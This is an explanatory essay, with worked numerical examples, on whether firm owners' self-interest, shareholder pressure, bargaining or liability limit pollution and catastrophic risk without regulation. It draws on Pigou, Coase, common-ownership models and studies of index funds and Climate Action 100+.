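# Whether firms limit pollution and catastrophic risk on their own, and when regulation is needed

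## Externalities and the claim that owners' self-interest prevents them

An externality is a cost or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the standard example. A factory owner decides how much smoke to release, and the neighbours have to wash soot out of their clothes and pay for medical care. Externalities can also be beneficial. For example, one company's research adds to knowledge that other people use without paying for it (Helbling, *What Are Externalities?*, 2010).

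The private cost of a product is what its maker pays for labour, materials, machinery and energy. The social cost is the private cost plus the harm to everyone else. When the two differ, the maker considers only the private cost and so produces too much.

Under the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, self-interested trade in a competitive market leads, given certain conditions, to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Externalities break those conditions and result in a market failure, an inefficient outcome in which self-interested trade leaves possible gains unrealised. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) also lists market power and poor information among the main causes of market failure, but considers externalities the most likely cause in environmental cases.

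Definitions differ on whether a harm is still an externality if the victim is compensated. In the glossary to its guidelines, EPA (2024) reserves the word for effects that are unintentional and uncompensated, but a note elsewhere in the guidelines, following a textbook, counts a harm as an externality even after compensation. Compensation affects a firm's decision mainly if the firm expects to pay it when making that decision. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to internalise the harm, which means treating a cost imposed on others as if it were its own.

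### A factory and a town

Suppose a factory releases six tonnes of soot a day over a town of 1,000 people. It can cut the soot with filters and cleaner fuel, but each tonne costs more to remove than the last. Economists call these cuts abatement, and the cost of cutting one more unit of pollution is the marginal abatement cost. An extra tonne of soot does more harm when there is already more in the air, so the first cuts prevent the most harm. The figures below are invented and are in dollars per day.

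| Tonnes cut | Cost of the last tonne cut | Damage which that cut prevents | Total cost of cuts | Damage remaining | Total burden on factory and town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 1 | 100 | 700 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 300 | 500 | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 500 | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,700 |
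| 6 | 600 | 200 | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |

A factory that bears none of the damage cuts no pollution, because cutting the first tonne would cost it $100 and bring it no return, even though it would spare the town $700 in damage. In their economics textbook, Krugman and Wells describe the same problem with sulphur dioxide, where a power plant saves money with every extra tonne it emits, but the people who fish in the lakes of the north-eastern United States have no control over the plant's decisions.

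Someone who counted both sides' money would keep cutting as long as the next tonne prevented more damage than it cost to cut, and so would cut three tonnes. The fourth costs exactly what it saves, and the fifth costs more. The efficient level of pollution is the level at which the next unit of abatement costs what it saves, here three tonnes a day. At that level the total burden is $1,500 a day, against $2,700 where the factory stops on its own. Leaving the decision to the factory therefore loses $1,200 a day.

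The efficient level of pollution is usually above zero. Removing the last tonne of soot would cost $600 and prevent $200 of damage. A complete ban on soot would leave the factory and the town with a combined burden of $2,100, no better than if the factory had cut a single tonne. EPA also warns against maximising benefits alone, which would justify any expense for the smallest improvement, and against minimising costs alone, which would usually mean doing nothing.

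The calculation ignores who gains and who loses. At the efficient level, the residents still bear $900 of damage a day, and the calculation doesn't settle whether anyone should compensate them. It requires a money value for illness and dirt, and EPA concedes that some losses, such as the loss of a species, may be impossible to price. It also assumes that soot disperses after doing its harm. For a pollutant that accumulates, the damage column would have to include the harm that a tonne emitted today does in every later year.

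The residents could in principle pay the factory to pollute less, since cutting the first tonne costs $100 and is worth $700 to them. But clean air is a public good: nobody can keep a resident from enjoying it, and one person breathing it leaves no less for others. If all suffer equally, each resident gains 70 cents a day from the first cut whether or not they contributed, so everyone has a reason to let the neighbours pay. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that polluters and victims can sometimes bargain their way to an efficient result, but that is hard in a town of 1,000 and much harder when the pollution affects the whole planet's atmosphere.

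### Pigou's conclusion

The British economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He argued that industrialists care about the private return on their investments and ignore the social return, so their self-interest misdirects resources when the two differ. One of his examples was factory smoke, which imposed a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" through damage to buildings and vegetables and through extra laundry, cleaning and lighting. Contracts between a firm and its customers could not fix this, because the victims were not parties to them. The state could, by taxing activities that harm outsiders and subsidising those that benefit them. Economists now call such a tax Pigouvian when it equals the damage that the next unit does to others. In the table, a charge equal to the damage from each tonne would lead the factory to cut three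 tonnes out of self-interest.

Pigou limited the argument in two ways that later users sometimes forget. First, he denied that losses caused only by competition are social costs. When a new electric lighting company takes business from the gasworks, the gasworks' owners lose money without having had any say, but buyers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. A harm that reaches outsiders only through competition is therefore no reason to tax the newcomer. Second, Pigou wrote that a gap between private and social returns gave only a "prima facie case" for intervention, because public authorities are themselves liable to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption.

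### Harm to outsiders and harm from ignorance

A firm can also do damage because it does not know better. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, recounts that Thomas Midgley, the engineer who developed leaded petrol, gave himself lead poisoning with the substance he insisted was safe. Midgley's own poisoning was not an externality, because he made the decision and suffered the harm himself. Better information would have given him every reason to stop.

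In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou discussed bad investment caused by ignorance separately from harms and benefits to third parties, and he proposed different remedies. For ignorance, he turned to institutions that supply knowledge, such as the German village banks that inquired into the purpose of a loan before granting it. He introduced taxes and subsidies only in a later chapter, to deal with effects on third parties.

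Real cases often combine ignorance and externalities. Lead from car exhausts also reached people who had no part in making or selling the fuel, and that part of the harm was an externality whatever the makers believed. One way to tell the two problems apart is to ask whether the firm would stop if it knew the full harm. If it would stop to protect itself, the problem was ignorance, and research, testing and disclosure can help. If it would carry on because the harm falls on other people, information alone will not help.

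Confusing a lack of incentive with a lack of knowledge can lead to the wrong policy. A tax works on a firm that has never studied the harm its soot does, as long as the government knows roughly what that harm is. If nobody knows, the government can't tell how high the tax should be.

### Why owners might hold back anyway

Pigou's industrialist considers only the firm's returns, but actual owners are also exposed to the harm their firms cause. They breathe the air, have some of their savings in other companies that pollution damages, and would die in a disaster that killed everyone. On this view, even a purely selfish owner has reason to avoid the worst harms, and regulation may add little except cost. Much of the argument's appeal is that it doesn't assume owners care about other people. Some commentators apply the same reasoning to companies that build artificial intelligence.

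The version about other assets has the most developed theory. A universal owner is an investor with holdings across most of the economy, including firms harmed by other firms it owns. Universal Asset Owners, an advocacy site, gives the example of a manufacturer that raises its earnings by polluting a river basin. The same investor also holds the water utility, the insurer and the farming company that bear the costs, so it may lose on balance. *Company level GHG emissions and an institutional investors active ownership objective* (Annabel, 2022) notes that economists were predicting in the 1990s that owners of many firms would internalise pollution. The first statistical tests of common ownership, however, mostly concerned prices.

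There is also evidence that owners' preferences affect firms' emissions. Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2025) examined the carbon emissions of 3,769 firms in 35 countries and estimated how much any controlling owners cared about the environment. Firms whose controlling owners cared little about it emitted about 25% more carbon than firms with no controlling owner. Dyck and colleagues nevertheless concluded that owners' preferences are "insufficient to address environmental externalities".

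The claim is therefore partly true. How much harm owners' self-interest prevents in a given case depends on how much of the harm falls on them, what others can make them pay, what their rivals do, and what they know.

Suppose that one person owns the factory and lives in the town, and that all 1,000 residents suffer equally from the soot. Cutting the first tonne costs the owner $100 a day and returns 70 cents in cleaner air, so the owner does not cut it. Now suppose that the owner also has the laundry and many of the houses, and so bears a fifth of all the damage. Cutting the first tonne is then worth $140 to the owner, who cuts it. Cutting the second is worth $120 and costs $200, so the owner stops after the first, and half of the $1,200 loss remains. To cut a third tonne willingly, the owner would have to bear more than 60% of the damage.

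Owners' incentive to cut pollution depends as much on their share of the cost as on their share of the harm. In the model in *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025), everyone benefits equally from cleaner air, and shareholders pay for it in proportion to their holdings. If the 1,000 residents owned the factory in equal parts, each would pay 10 cents for cutting the first tonne and gain 70 cents, and together they would choose the efficient level. A single large owner would not, because that owner would pay most of the cost but get the same benefit as every other resident.

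Owners can impose risk on others even when a catastrophe would kill them too. An owner who accepts a 1% chance of dying in return for a fortune imposes the same 1% chance on people who get no part of the fortune. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, he argues that another unit of effort at preventing extinction benefits society more than it benefits whoever makes the effort. Survival is a public good on the largest scale, and Leigh counts future generations, who cannot bargain or sue, among the beneficiaries.

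Courts, tax authorities and angry customers can make a company's owners pay for harm they would not otherwise bear. In the example, the owner's incentive is the same whether 60% of the damage reaches them through dirty laundry or through lawsuits. But a company cannot pay more than it has, and its shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested, so beyond that point a larger disaster does not increase their financial loss.

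An owner gains less from restraint when someone else will do the damage anyway. If the factory raises its prices to pay for filters and its customers move to a dirtier plant across the river, the owner loses business and still breathes the soot. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes an extreme case, in which people who would never deploy a dangerous AI system if the choice were theirs alone have a reason to deploy one because they believe others will use enough of them to destroy humanity anyway. Competition can therefore defeat self-restraint even among owners who would bear the full harm. A rule that binds every competitor changes that incentive, while a warning to one of them may not.

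Self-interest restrains owners only from harms they recognise. EPA observes that environmental damage is often hard to trace to its source, appears far away and takes a long time to develop. An owner may therefore be among the victims without knowing it. A firm that wrongly believes its product is safe will not hold back, however large its owners' share of the harm.

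## Working out how much of the harm falls on the owners

Owners may prevent a particular harm out of self-interest or concern for other people. Whether they do depends on how large their stakes are, what else they own and who controls the votes.

### Large and small stakes

The model by Kwok and colleagues yields a simple rule for which owners want a clean-up. Suppose that it costs *c* in total and gives each of the *N* people in the society a benefit of *b*. An owner with a share *α* of the firm pays *αc*, and so backs the project only if *b* is greater than *αc*, which is the same as

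*b/c > α*

Society as a whole gains *Nb* and pays *c*, so the project is worth doing if

*b/c > 1/N*

The two conditions match only when *α* = 1/*N*, as in the factory that all the residents owned equally.

Suppose a plant pollutes the air of a city of a million people. Cleaning it up would cost $60 million and would be worth $100 to each resident, or $100 million to the whole city. A resident who owned a millionth of the firm would pay $60 for a benefit of $100 and would favor the cleanup. One who owned 1% would pay $600,000 for the same $100. Resident owners would favor it only if their share of the firm were less than $100 divided by $60 million, or one part in 600,000. If the firm were worth $6 billion, a share of that size would be worth $10,000.

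Very small owners, by contrast, favour too much clean-up. A $150 million clean-up would cost more than it was worth, but an owner with one two-millionth of the firm would still vote for it, because they would pay only $75 for a benefit of $100. A resident with no shares would favour any project that did some good, whatever it cost the firm.

### Whose vote decides

Shareholders usually have one vote per share, so large owners count for more. The deciding vote belongs to the weighted median owner, whose stake takes the total past half when stakes are added up from smallest to largest. Kwok and colleagues prove that, if everyone votes in their own interest, the firm carries out a project only when *b/c* exceeds that owner's share.

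In one example, a firm has six owners, and the largest, F, gives 6% of the firm to one of the others.

| Transfer | Holdings after the transfer, smallest first (%) | Weighted median owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 7, B 10, C 15, D 15, E 20, F 33 | E, with 20% |
| F to A | B 10, A 13, C 15, D 15, E 20, F 27 | D, with 15% |
| F to D | A 7, B 10, C 15, E 20, D 21, F 27 | E, with 20% |
| F to E | A 7, B 10, C 15, D 15, E 26, F 27 | E, with 26% |

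At the start, A, B, C and D have 47% of the shares between them, so they need E's vote to approve a project. A gift of shares to A raises their total to 53%, and they can then approve a project that E opposes. A gift to E makes approval harder, because E still has the deciding vote but now pays 26% of the cost instead of 20%. Spreading ownership more evenly among existing owners can therefore increase pollution, although Kwok and colleagues expect that it will usually reduce it. A transfer to someone who had no shares never increases pollution in their model.

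None of these transfers would help a large city much. In a city of a million residents, the original six-owner firm would carry out only projects worth more than 200,000 times their cost. After the gift to A, that threshold would fall to 150,000 times.

The owners of the plant in the example would approve the $60 million clean-up only if those who each hold less than one part in 600,000 of the firm cast more than half of the votes. That would take over 300,000 such owners, and they would all have to vote. Van Benthem told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that only about 30% of small retail shareholders vote. If 30% of the small owners' shares and all of the large owners' shares were voted, the small owners would need to own about 77% of the firm to win.

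Equal wealth wouldn't solve the problem if each firm still had few owners. Suppose 60% of a country's people own shares, but only a tenth of those shareholders own any given firm, in equal parts. Each firm then belongs to 6% of the population, and it will approve a project only if the total benefit is at least about 17 times the cost.

How far the pollution travels determines who counts as society in this calculation. Soot that settles on one town affects few people, so even a modest number of local owners may make up a large share of them. Carbon dioxide affects the whole world, so a firm that goes from 1,000 owners to 10,000 is still owned by a tiny fraction of humanity. For this reason, Kwok and colleagues think their predictions probably apply less to carbon dioxide than to particles in the air. Owners who live far from a local polluter gain nothing from a clean-up, so for them *b* is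 zero and they oppose every project that costs money.

Kwok and colleagues did not test the model on data. They suggest doing so by comparing votes within the same firm. If the model is right, small owners should support environmental proposals more often than large owners do.

### Owners who also hold the victims' shares

Suppose that a universal owner holds the same fraction *s* of every listed firm. One of those firms could spend *c* to prevent total damage of *D*, and a fraction *f* of that damage would otherwise fall on firms in the portfolio. The investor pays *s* × *c* and saves *s* × *f* × *D*. Since *s* appears on both sides, it cancels, and the investor gains if

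*f × D > c*

For society, the clean-up is worthwhile whenever *D* is greater than *c*.

In the city, the clean-up cost *c* is $60 million and the damage *D* is $100 million. Suppose that *f*, the share of the damage that falls on listed firms, is 30%, through employees' sick days, insurance claims and corroded buildings. An investor with 5% of every firm would pay $3 million for the clean-up and save $1.5 million, and so would oppose it. The investor would support it only if listed firms bore more than 60% of the damage. If the clean-up cost $20 million, the investor would pay $1 million to save $1.5 million and would support it. With *f* at 30%, a universal owner would favour preventing damage only if prevention cost less than 30 cents per dollar of damage, although society as a whole would gain whenever it cost less than a dollar.

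Because *s* cancels, a saver with a few hundred dollars in a fund that tracks the whole market has the same interest as the world's largest asset manager, though the manager can do more about it. The condition also holds however far the pollution travels, as long as the investor's holdings are spread as widely. This argument is therefore more promising for carbon dioxide than the one about the air that owners themselves breathe.

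In *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (1996), the economists Robert Hansen and John Lott argued that diversified shareholders want managers to maximise the value of the shareholders' whole portfolios, even when this lowers the value of the managers' own firms. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon applied the idea to climate change, where a diversified investor may profit from making an oil company cut its emissions even if that company's shares fall.

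Much of the harm falls outside investors' portfolios. Dharmapala and Khanna (2021), in *Controlling Externalities*, point out that individuals and private companies bear much of the harm from climate change, and that the victims of hate speech on digital platforms are mostly individuals. Some of these losses reach listed firms indirectly, for instance when customers made poorer by the harm buy less. But a child's asthma, an uninsured home lost to flooding or the extinction of a species would enter the calculation only to the extent that a listed firm lost money from it. A harm that consists mostly of illness and early death will therefore have a low *f*, even if *D* is enormous.

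Real investors rarely own the same share of every firm. Dharmapala and Khanna give the example of a shareholder who controls one firm with a 60% stake and owns 7% of each of ten others. The controlled firm causes each of the ten a loss of $100, and it could prevent all ten losses by spending $110. The shareholder would bear $70 of the losses but only $66 of the spending on precautions, so would choose to take them. If the precautions cost $120, the shareholder's part would rise to $72, and the firm would not take them even though they would save the other firms $1,000.

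Applying this to a real firm means comparing the owner's stake in the polluter with the owner's stake in the victims. In this example, the controller owns less than an eighth as much of the victims as of the polluter, so the controller will act only if the damage to other firms is more than eight times the cost of prevention. An investor with a larger stake in the victims than in the polluter would have the opposite bias and might demand precautions that cost more than they saved. The polluter's other shareholders could reasonably object, since they would pay for benefits to firms they did not own. Company law may also limit what a controller can do at the expense of minority shareholders.

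The same incentive can also harm outsiders. An investor who owns all the airlines on a route gains if they stop competing and raise fares, while the passengers lose. Dharmapala and Khanna leave this case out of their main analysis, but they note that it reverses their conclusion, because when the concern is competition, the public is better off if controlling owners are *not* diversified.

The savers who own a fund's assets can also gain much more from a clean-up than the company that manages them. Suppose the investor with 5% of every firm is a fund, *f* is 80% and the $60 million clean-up goes ahead. The portfolio gains 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. If the manager charges a fee of 0.1% of assets a year, its income rises by $1,000 a year. That would cover only a few meetings with the polluter, and rival funds that did none of the work would gain in proportion to their own holdings. A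 manager might still press for lower emissions to attract savers who care about the climate, but that is a different motive from protecting the portfolio.

### Owners who care about other people

Most people would give up something to spare others a serious harm. Milton Friedman argued that companies should still concentrate on profit and let shareholders spend their own money on good causes. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this division works only if shareholders can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. In the city, the plant could pay out the $60 million instead of cleaning up, but its owners could hardly use the money to remove the soot from the air. If they care about the residents, they would be better off with a cleaner plant and a smaller dividend.

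How much owners need to care about other people before they vote for a clean-up depends on their stakes. The next table shows this for the $60 million clean-up, assuming each owner lives in the city. The last column gives the minimum value an owner must place on a dollar of net gain to everyone else, including the other shareholders, to vote in favour.

| Owner's share of the firm | Cost to the owner | Benefit to the owner | Value the owner must place on another person's dollar |
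|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | $60 | $100 | None |
| 0.01% | $6,000 | $100 | 0.015 cents |
| 1% | $600,000 | $100 | 1.5 cents |
| 20% | $12 million | $100 | 23 cents |
| 100% | $60 million | $100 | 60 cents |

An owner with 0.01% of the shares would have to be almost completely indifferent to other people to vote against the clean-up. A vote matters only when it is decisive, and a decisive vote makes every other shareholder contribute too. The owner gives up $6,000, and the rest of the city gains about $40 million. A sole owner faces a much harder choice because they pay the whole cost themselves.

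In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales compared shareholder voting with selling a polluting company's shares or boycotting its products. They found that voting leads to the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while selling does so only if everyone cares a good deal. When concerned investors sell, the price falls slightly and less concerned investors buy. The company changes its behaviour only if enough people sell to make raising capital more expensive for it than cleaning up. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2025), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated that divestment affects the cost of capital too little to change companies' investment decisions much.

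Selling works better than voting when most shareholders are purely selfish, because the concerned minority would lose every vote. Some investors try voting and talking to the company first, and sell if that fails. The Church of England, for example, sold its oil and gas shares after Shell and BP weakened their emissions targets in 2023. An index fund cannot do this, because it must hold a company's shares for as long as the company is in the index.

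The argument for voting holds only if the people who care are the ones who vote. Many savers own shares through funds, and the fund manager usually votes on their behalf. In some firms, a founder, a family or a state can outvote all the other shareholders. Most of the evidence on what investors have achieved comes from these two situations.

### The three largest index-fund managers

BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street are the closest thing to universal owners in today's stock markets. Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues (2020), in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World*, examined whether companies emitted less after the three bought more of their shares. They used 42,193 annual observations of companies in 24 developed countries from 2005 to 2018.

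The three managers talk to only a minority of the companies they invest in. BlackRock held calls or meetings with 1,458 companies in the year to June 2019, about 9% of those in its portfolio. State Street's figure for 2018 was 5%, and Vanguard's for the second half of that year was 3%. They were more likely to approach companies with high emissions and companies in which they had larger stakes. The link with emissions disappeared when Ormazabal and colleagues looked only at conversations about subjects other than the environment.

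Among large companies, an increase of about 2 percentage points in the three managers' combined stake was associated with emissions about 2% lower. The association became statistically significant once the combined stake passed 3 to 4%, and it was stronger in the later years, when the three had made more public environmental commitments. BlackRock and State Street accounted for most of the association. Ormazabal and colleagues found no significant reduction among smaller companies.

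To check whether index funds had simply bought more shares in companies that were going to cut their emissions anyway, Ormazabal and colleagues used the yearly revision of two American share indexes. The Russell 1000 contains the 1,000 largest companies and the Russell 2000 contains the next 2,000. Small movements in share prices decide which index a company near the boundary is placed in. A company that falls in the Russell 2000 tends to gain index-fund owners, because more of the money that follows that index goes to its largest members. Companies whose index-fund ownership rose in this way later had lower emissions. This is the study's best evidence that the owners caused the change, but it covers only American companies near the boundary.

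The effect is small compared with the problem. Ormazabal and colleagues cite an estimate that world emissions would have to fall by around 5% a year to limit warming to 1.5 degrees, and they warn against reading their own result as a 2% cut every year. A company can also lower its emissions by selling a dirty plant, which may not reduce pollution at all. The study also doesn't show whether managers are protecting the portfolio or trying to please clients.

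Asset managers can still win changes when a company's directors need their votes. Condon describes how BlackRock, then Exxon's largest shareholder, voted against two of its directors in 2017 because the company did not allow directors to discuss climate strategy with shareholders. Exxon then changed that policy and reconsidered its opposition to disclosing climate risks. But disclosure is a much smaller concession than producing less oil.

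### Firms with a controlling owner

An index fund has little leverage over a company if one shareholder chooses the board. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether this affected where the same three managers spent their effort, using data on their conversations with companies about environmental issues in 2018 and 2019. In seven countries where controlling owners are relatively rare, including the United States and Britain, the managers held about 0.06 such conversations per billion dollars of stock-market value, compared with 0.009 in the rest of the 78-country sample. After adjusting for differences such as national income, population and emissions, Dharmapala and Khanna estimated that the rate was about 640% higher in the seven countries.

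The comparison is between countries rather than individual companies, misses any private meetings the managers did not disclose, and measures effort rather than results. But the managers have good reason to focus where they expect to succeed, and many of the companies that matter most for the climate are elsewhere. Dharmapala and Khanna found that most of the world's largest car and energy companies had a controlling owner, typically a founding family in the car industry and often a state in energy.

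A controlling owner with investments across the economy could be more effective than an index fund at limiting the harm a firm does to other firms, because the owner wouldn't have to persuade anyone. Dharmapala and Khanna therefore looked at 24 people who controlled large technology companies and estimated the share of their personal wealth held in those companies. The average was 65%, and it was over 90% for the controllers of Amazon and Facebook. So these people had little invested in the other firms that their own company might harm.

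Controllers did not need all those shares to stay in charge. The median controller in the sample owned only 7% of the company's ordinary shares. Many companies issue a special class of shares with extra votes, which would allow a founder to sell most of the ordinary ones and buy a broad portfolio without losing control. Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that founders keep their shares because they are too optimistic about their own companies or want to postpone capital gains tax, and that other shareholders may want them to keep a strong stake in the company's success. Both researchers doubt that any reform would do much to change this, and they see few alternatives to regulation and liability for firms of this kind.

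### Investors acting together

Coalitions let investors share the cost of pressing companies to change. In Climate Action 100+, the largest of them, members divide up the work of talking to some of the world's biggest emitters. They ask for board oversight of climate risk, disclosure, and emissions targets in line with the Paris Agreement. The coalition began in December 2017 with 225 investors and had more than 700 by 2023, when its members together owned an average of 19.5% of each company on its list.

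Early on, companies on the list improved their disclosure and targets more than other companies did, and one study found that they also emitted less per dollar of revenue. But these companies were among the most conspicuous polluters in the world, and many might have acted without the coalition. Emissions per dollar can also fall just because prices rise, as happened at oil and gas companies in 2022.

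Hastreiter (2026), in *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, dealt with these problems by looking at how the coalition chose its companies. The coalition took the first 100 from one database's ranking of emitters. Emissions data were so uncertain that only 46 of them appeared in the top 100 of a rival database, and 23 were not in its top 300. Being on the list was therefore partly a matter of chance, so similar companies that missed it provided a fair comparison. Investors then added 61 more companies at their discretion, and may have picked some that they expected to cooperate.

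Hastreiter compared companies on the list with other large emitters in the same industries, before and after the coalition approached them. The study measured emissions per unit of physical output, such as a tonne of steel, and included emissions from customers' use of the product where these were important. It covered 226 companies from 2014 to 2022. A separate analysis used a language model to measure how much of 425 companies' annual reports dealt with climate change.

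The coalition had no statistically significant effect on emissions per unit of output or on disclosure. Companies on the list set more ambitious medium- and long-term targets, but not short-term ones. That effect came mainly from the 61 companies that investors had picked themselves, so the coalition may not have caused it. Companies in which members owned more shares did not respond significantly more. Hastreiter also found no sign that members had become more effective with companies outside the list.

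This is better evidence on the coalition than the earlier comparisons, though it does not prove that the effect was zero. Only 50 of the first 100 companies had usable emissions data, and that sample could be too small to detect a change like the 2% that Ormazabal and colleagues associated with index-fund ownership. Some investments in cleaner production may also have taken effect after 2022. The paper discloses that Hastreiter works at the research centre that supplies data to the coalition. If anything, that connection would seem to favour a positive result.

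By the time the study appeared, the coalition had lost several of its largest members. In February 2024, the investment arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. According to Insurance Journal's *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back* (2024), these decisions removed nearly $14 trillion of assets from the coalition. Invesco and Pimco also left. S&P Global reported that none of the five largest American asset managers remained.

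The coalition had recently asked members to take stronger action against companies that were slow to change. State Street told Fortune (2024) that the new requirements conflicted with its independent approach to voting and dealing with companies. Republican politicians had also accused the coalition of acting as a cartel, which exposed members to legal and political risk unrelated to the damage climate change might do to their portfolios. New York City's comptroller, Brad Lander, whose pension funds were clients of all three firms, accused them of giving in to climate change deniers.

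Membership had never guaranteed support in a vote. Stewart and Meng (2024), in *Climate Action 100+ Departures Put Proxy Voting in the Spotlight*, looked at 20 climate resolutions that the coalition had flagged to its members. The five managers that left or cut back their involvement had supported 45% of them on average, with individual managers ranging from 10% to 95%. An investor's voting record is therefore a better guide to its influence on a polluter than its membership of a coalition.

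More than 600 investors still belonged to Climate Action 100+ in July 2025, and its list had 169 companies. The departures left members owning a smaller share of those companies, but Hastreiter found that larger holdings had not produced larger cuts, so there is little reason to think that this alone will raise emissions. It would be more serious if governments withdrew their own rules because they expected shareholder pressure to replace them. Van Benthem, whose model gives small shareholders an unusually large role, told Knowledge at Wharton that he considers regulation "much more effective than voluntary shareholder action". He sees mobilising small shareholders as something to try when governments are weakening regulation.

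## Checking whether bargaining, lawsuits or reputation make firms pay

Owners who would not cut pollution for their own sake may still cut it if other people can make them pay. Victims can bargain with the firm or sue it, and customers, workers and investors can leave. None of this needs a tax or a regulator, although bargaining and lawsuits depend on courts.

### A bargain between a factory and a laundry

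Suppose the factory's soot falls on a single laundry instead of a town of 1,000 people, and the laundry bears all $2,700 of the daily damage. Cutting three tonnes still costs the factory $600 a day and saves the laundry $1,800.

If the law lets the factory emit freely, the laundry can pay it to cut back. Any payment between $600 and $1,800 a day for a cut of three tonnes leaves both sides better off. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory has to buy permission to emit. Releasing three tonnes instead of none saves the factory $1,500 a day and does $900 of damage, so any payment between those amounts leaves both sides better off.

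The factory cuts three tonnes in both cases, and the total burden is $1,500 a day. The law affects only who pays. The laundry pays the factory at least $600 in the first case and receives at least $900 from it in the second. The general claim, known as the Coase theorem, is that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever starts with the right.

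*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the example of a cattle-raiser whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops. Keeping the steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 with or without liability for the damage. A liable cattle-raiser must pay the farmer $3 in compensation, and one who isn't liable turns down the $3 that the farmer would offer to be rid of the steer.

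Coase also objected to the assumption that the polluter should always be the one to act. Suppose the laundry could avoid all the damage by drying its sheets indoors for $800 a day, which is cheaper than any combination of filter costs and soot damage. The laundry would move indoors whether or not the factory had to pay for the damage, at the factory's expense if it did and at its own expense if it didn't. A tax that ignored this option would make the factory spend $600 a day on filters, and the laundry would still move indoors to avoid the remaining $900 of damage.

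Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". In *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, Medema (2020) writes that Coase never intended to offer a theorem and that his negotiated solutions were little more than a "convenient fiction" for showing what was wrong with Pigou's approach.

### Why bargaining fails with many victims

To strike a bargain, people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. In the town of 1,000, moving to the efficient level of soot would yield a total gain of $1,200 a day, or $1.20 per resident. If arranging and enforcing the deal cost more than $1.20 a day per resident, it would not be worth making.

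Some residents may also hold out for more money. Suppose each of 1,000 residents has a right to clean air and the factory needs everyone's consent. The factory would pay at most $1,500 a day to emit three tonnes, which would do 90 cents of damage to each resident. If 997 residents accepted 90 cents and the other three demanded $250 each, the total would be $1,647 and the factory would refuse. Giving the right to the factory would remove the holdouts, but residents would again wait for their neighbours to pay, and some might be unable to afford to contribute.

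Bargaining also requires the parties to know who has the right, because neither will pay for something it believes it already owns. Coase discusses an English case from 1879 in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next door. The judges said that whether something was a nuisance depended on the neighbourhood, so a fashionable London square and a district of tanneries might have different standards. Under such a rule, neighbours may not know who has to pay whom until a court decides.

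People cannot bargain over a harm if they do not know about it or are not yet born. Today's residents could accept money to put up with a chemical that stays in the soil for centuries, but later residents would bear much of the harm without being paid.

One solution is for a single owner to buy both the factory and the laundry and weigh the damage against the cost of filters. Coase pointed out that this becomes too expensive when smoke affects many people in many lines of business. He thought economists tended to overestimate the benefits of government regulation, but that regulation was particularly likely to help in such cases.

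### What a lawsuit costs the firm

Liability does not require the victims to agree on anything in advance. Suppose that *p* is the chance of an accident, *H* is the harm it would do and *A* is the value of the firm's assets. A firm that is liable for the harm and cares only about money will choose the precautions that minimise

*precaution cost + p × min(A, H)*

where min(*A*, *H*) is the smaller of the two amounts, since the firm cannot pay more than it has. Society would want it to minimise precaution cost + *p* × *H*. The two are the same as long as the firm can pay for all the harm.

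Suppose a firm with $100 million in assets could cause an accident costing $1 billion. It could cut the annual chance of the accident from 2% to 1% by spending $5 million a year.

| Per year | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accident | 2% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $20 million | $10 million |
| Expected damages paid by the firm | $2 million | $1 million |
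| Cost of the precaution | 0 | $5 million |
| Total cost to society | $20 million | $15 million |
| Total cost to the firm | $2 million | $6 million |

The precaution is worth $10 million a year to society but only $1 million to the firm, so the firm does not take it. The firm would take it only if it had more than $500 million to lose.

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) is the standard analysis of firms that cannot pay for the harm they might do. It shows that such a firm may take too little care and may also take up activities that it should avoid. Suppose the firm in the table earns $12 million a year before the cost of accidents, and nobody else benefits from its work. Even with the precaution, it does more harm than good, because the total cost to society is $15 million. But its owners expect to pay only $2 million and keep the other $10 million, so they carry on.

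A firm's incentive to take precautions also depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would treat the $5 million precaution as proper care, taking it would remove the firm's whole expected bill instead of halving it. The firm would then take the precaution if it had more than $250 million in assets, half the figure under strict liability. The firm with $100 million still would not take it. The negligence rule also requires courts to know what proper care is, and a careful firm pays nothing for accidents that happen anyway.

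A firm like this has little reason to buy liability insurance unless someone requires it to, because nine-tenths of the premium for full cover would go toward damages the firm could not pay itself.

### A ruling that protected parent companies

A large company can limit what it stands to lose by putting a dangerous plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay for the damage, the victims usually have no claim on the parent.

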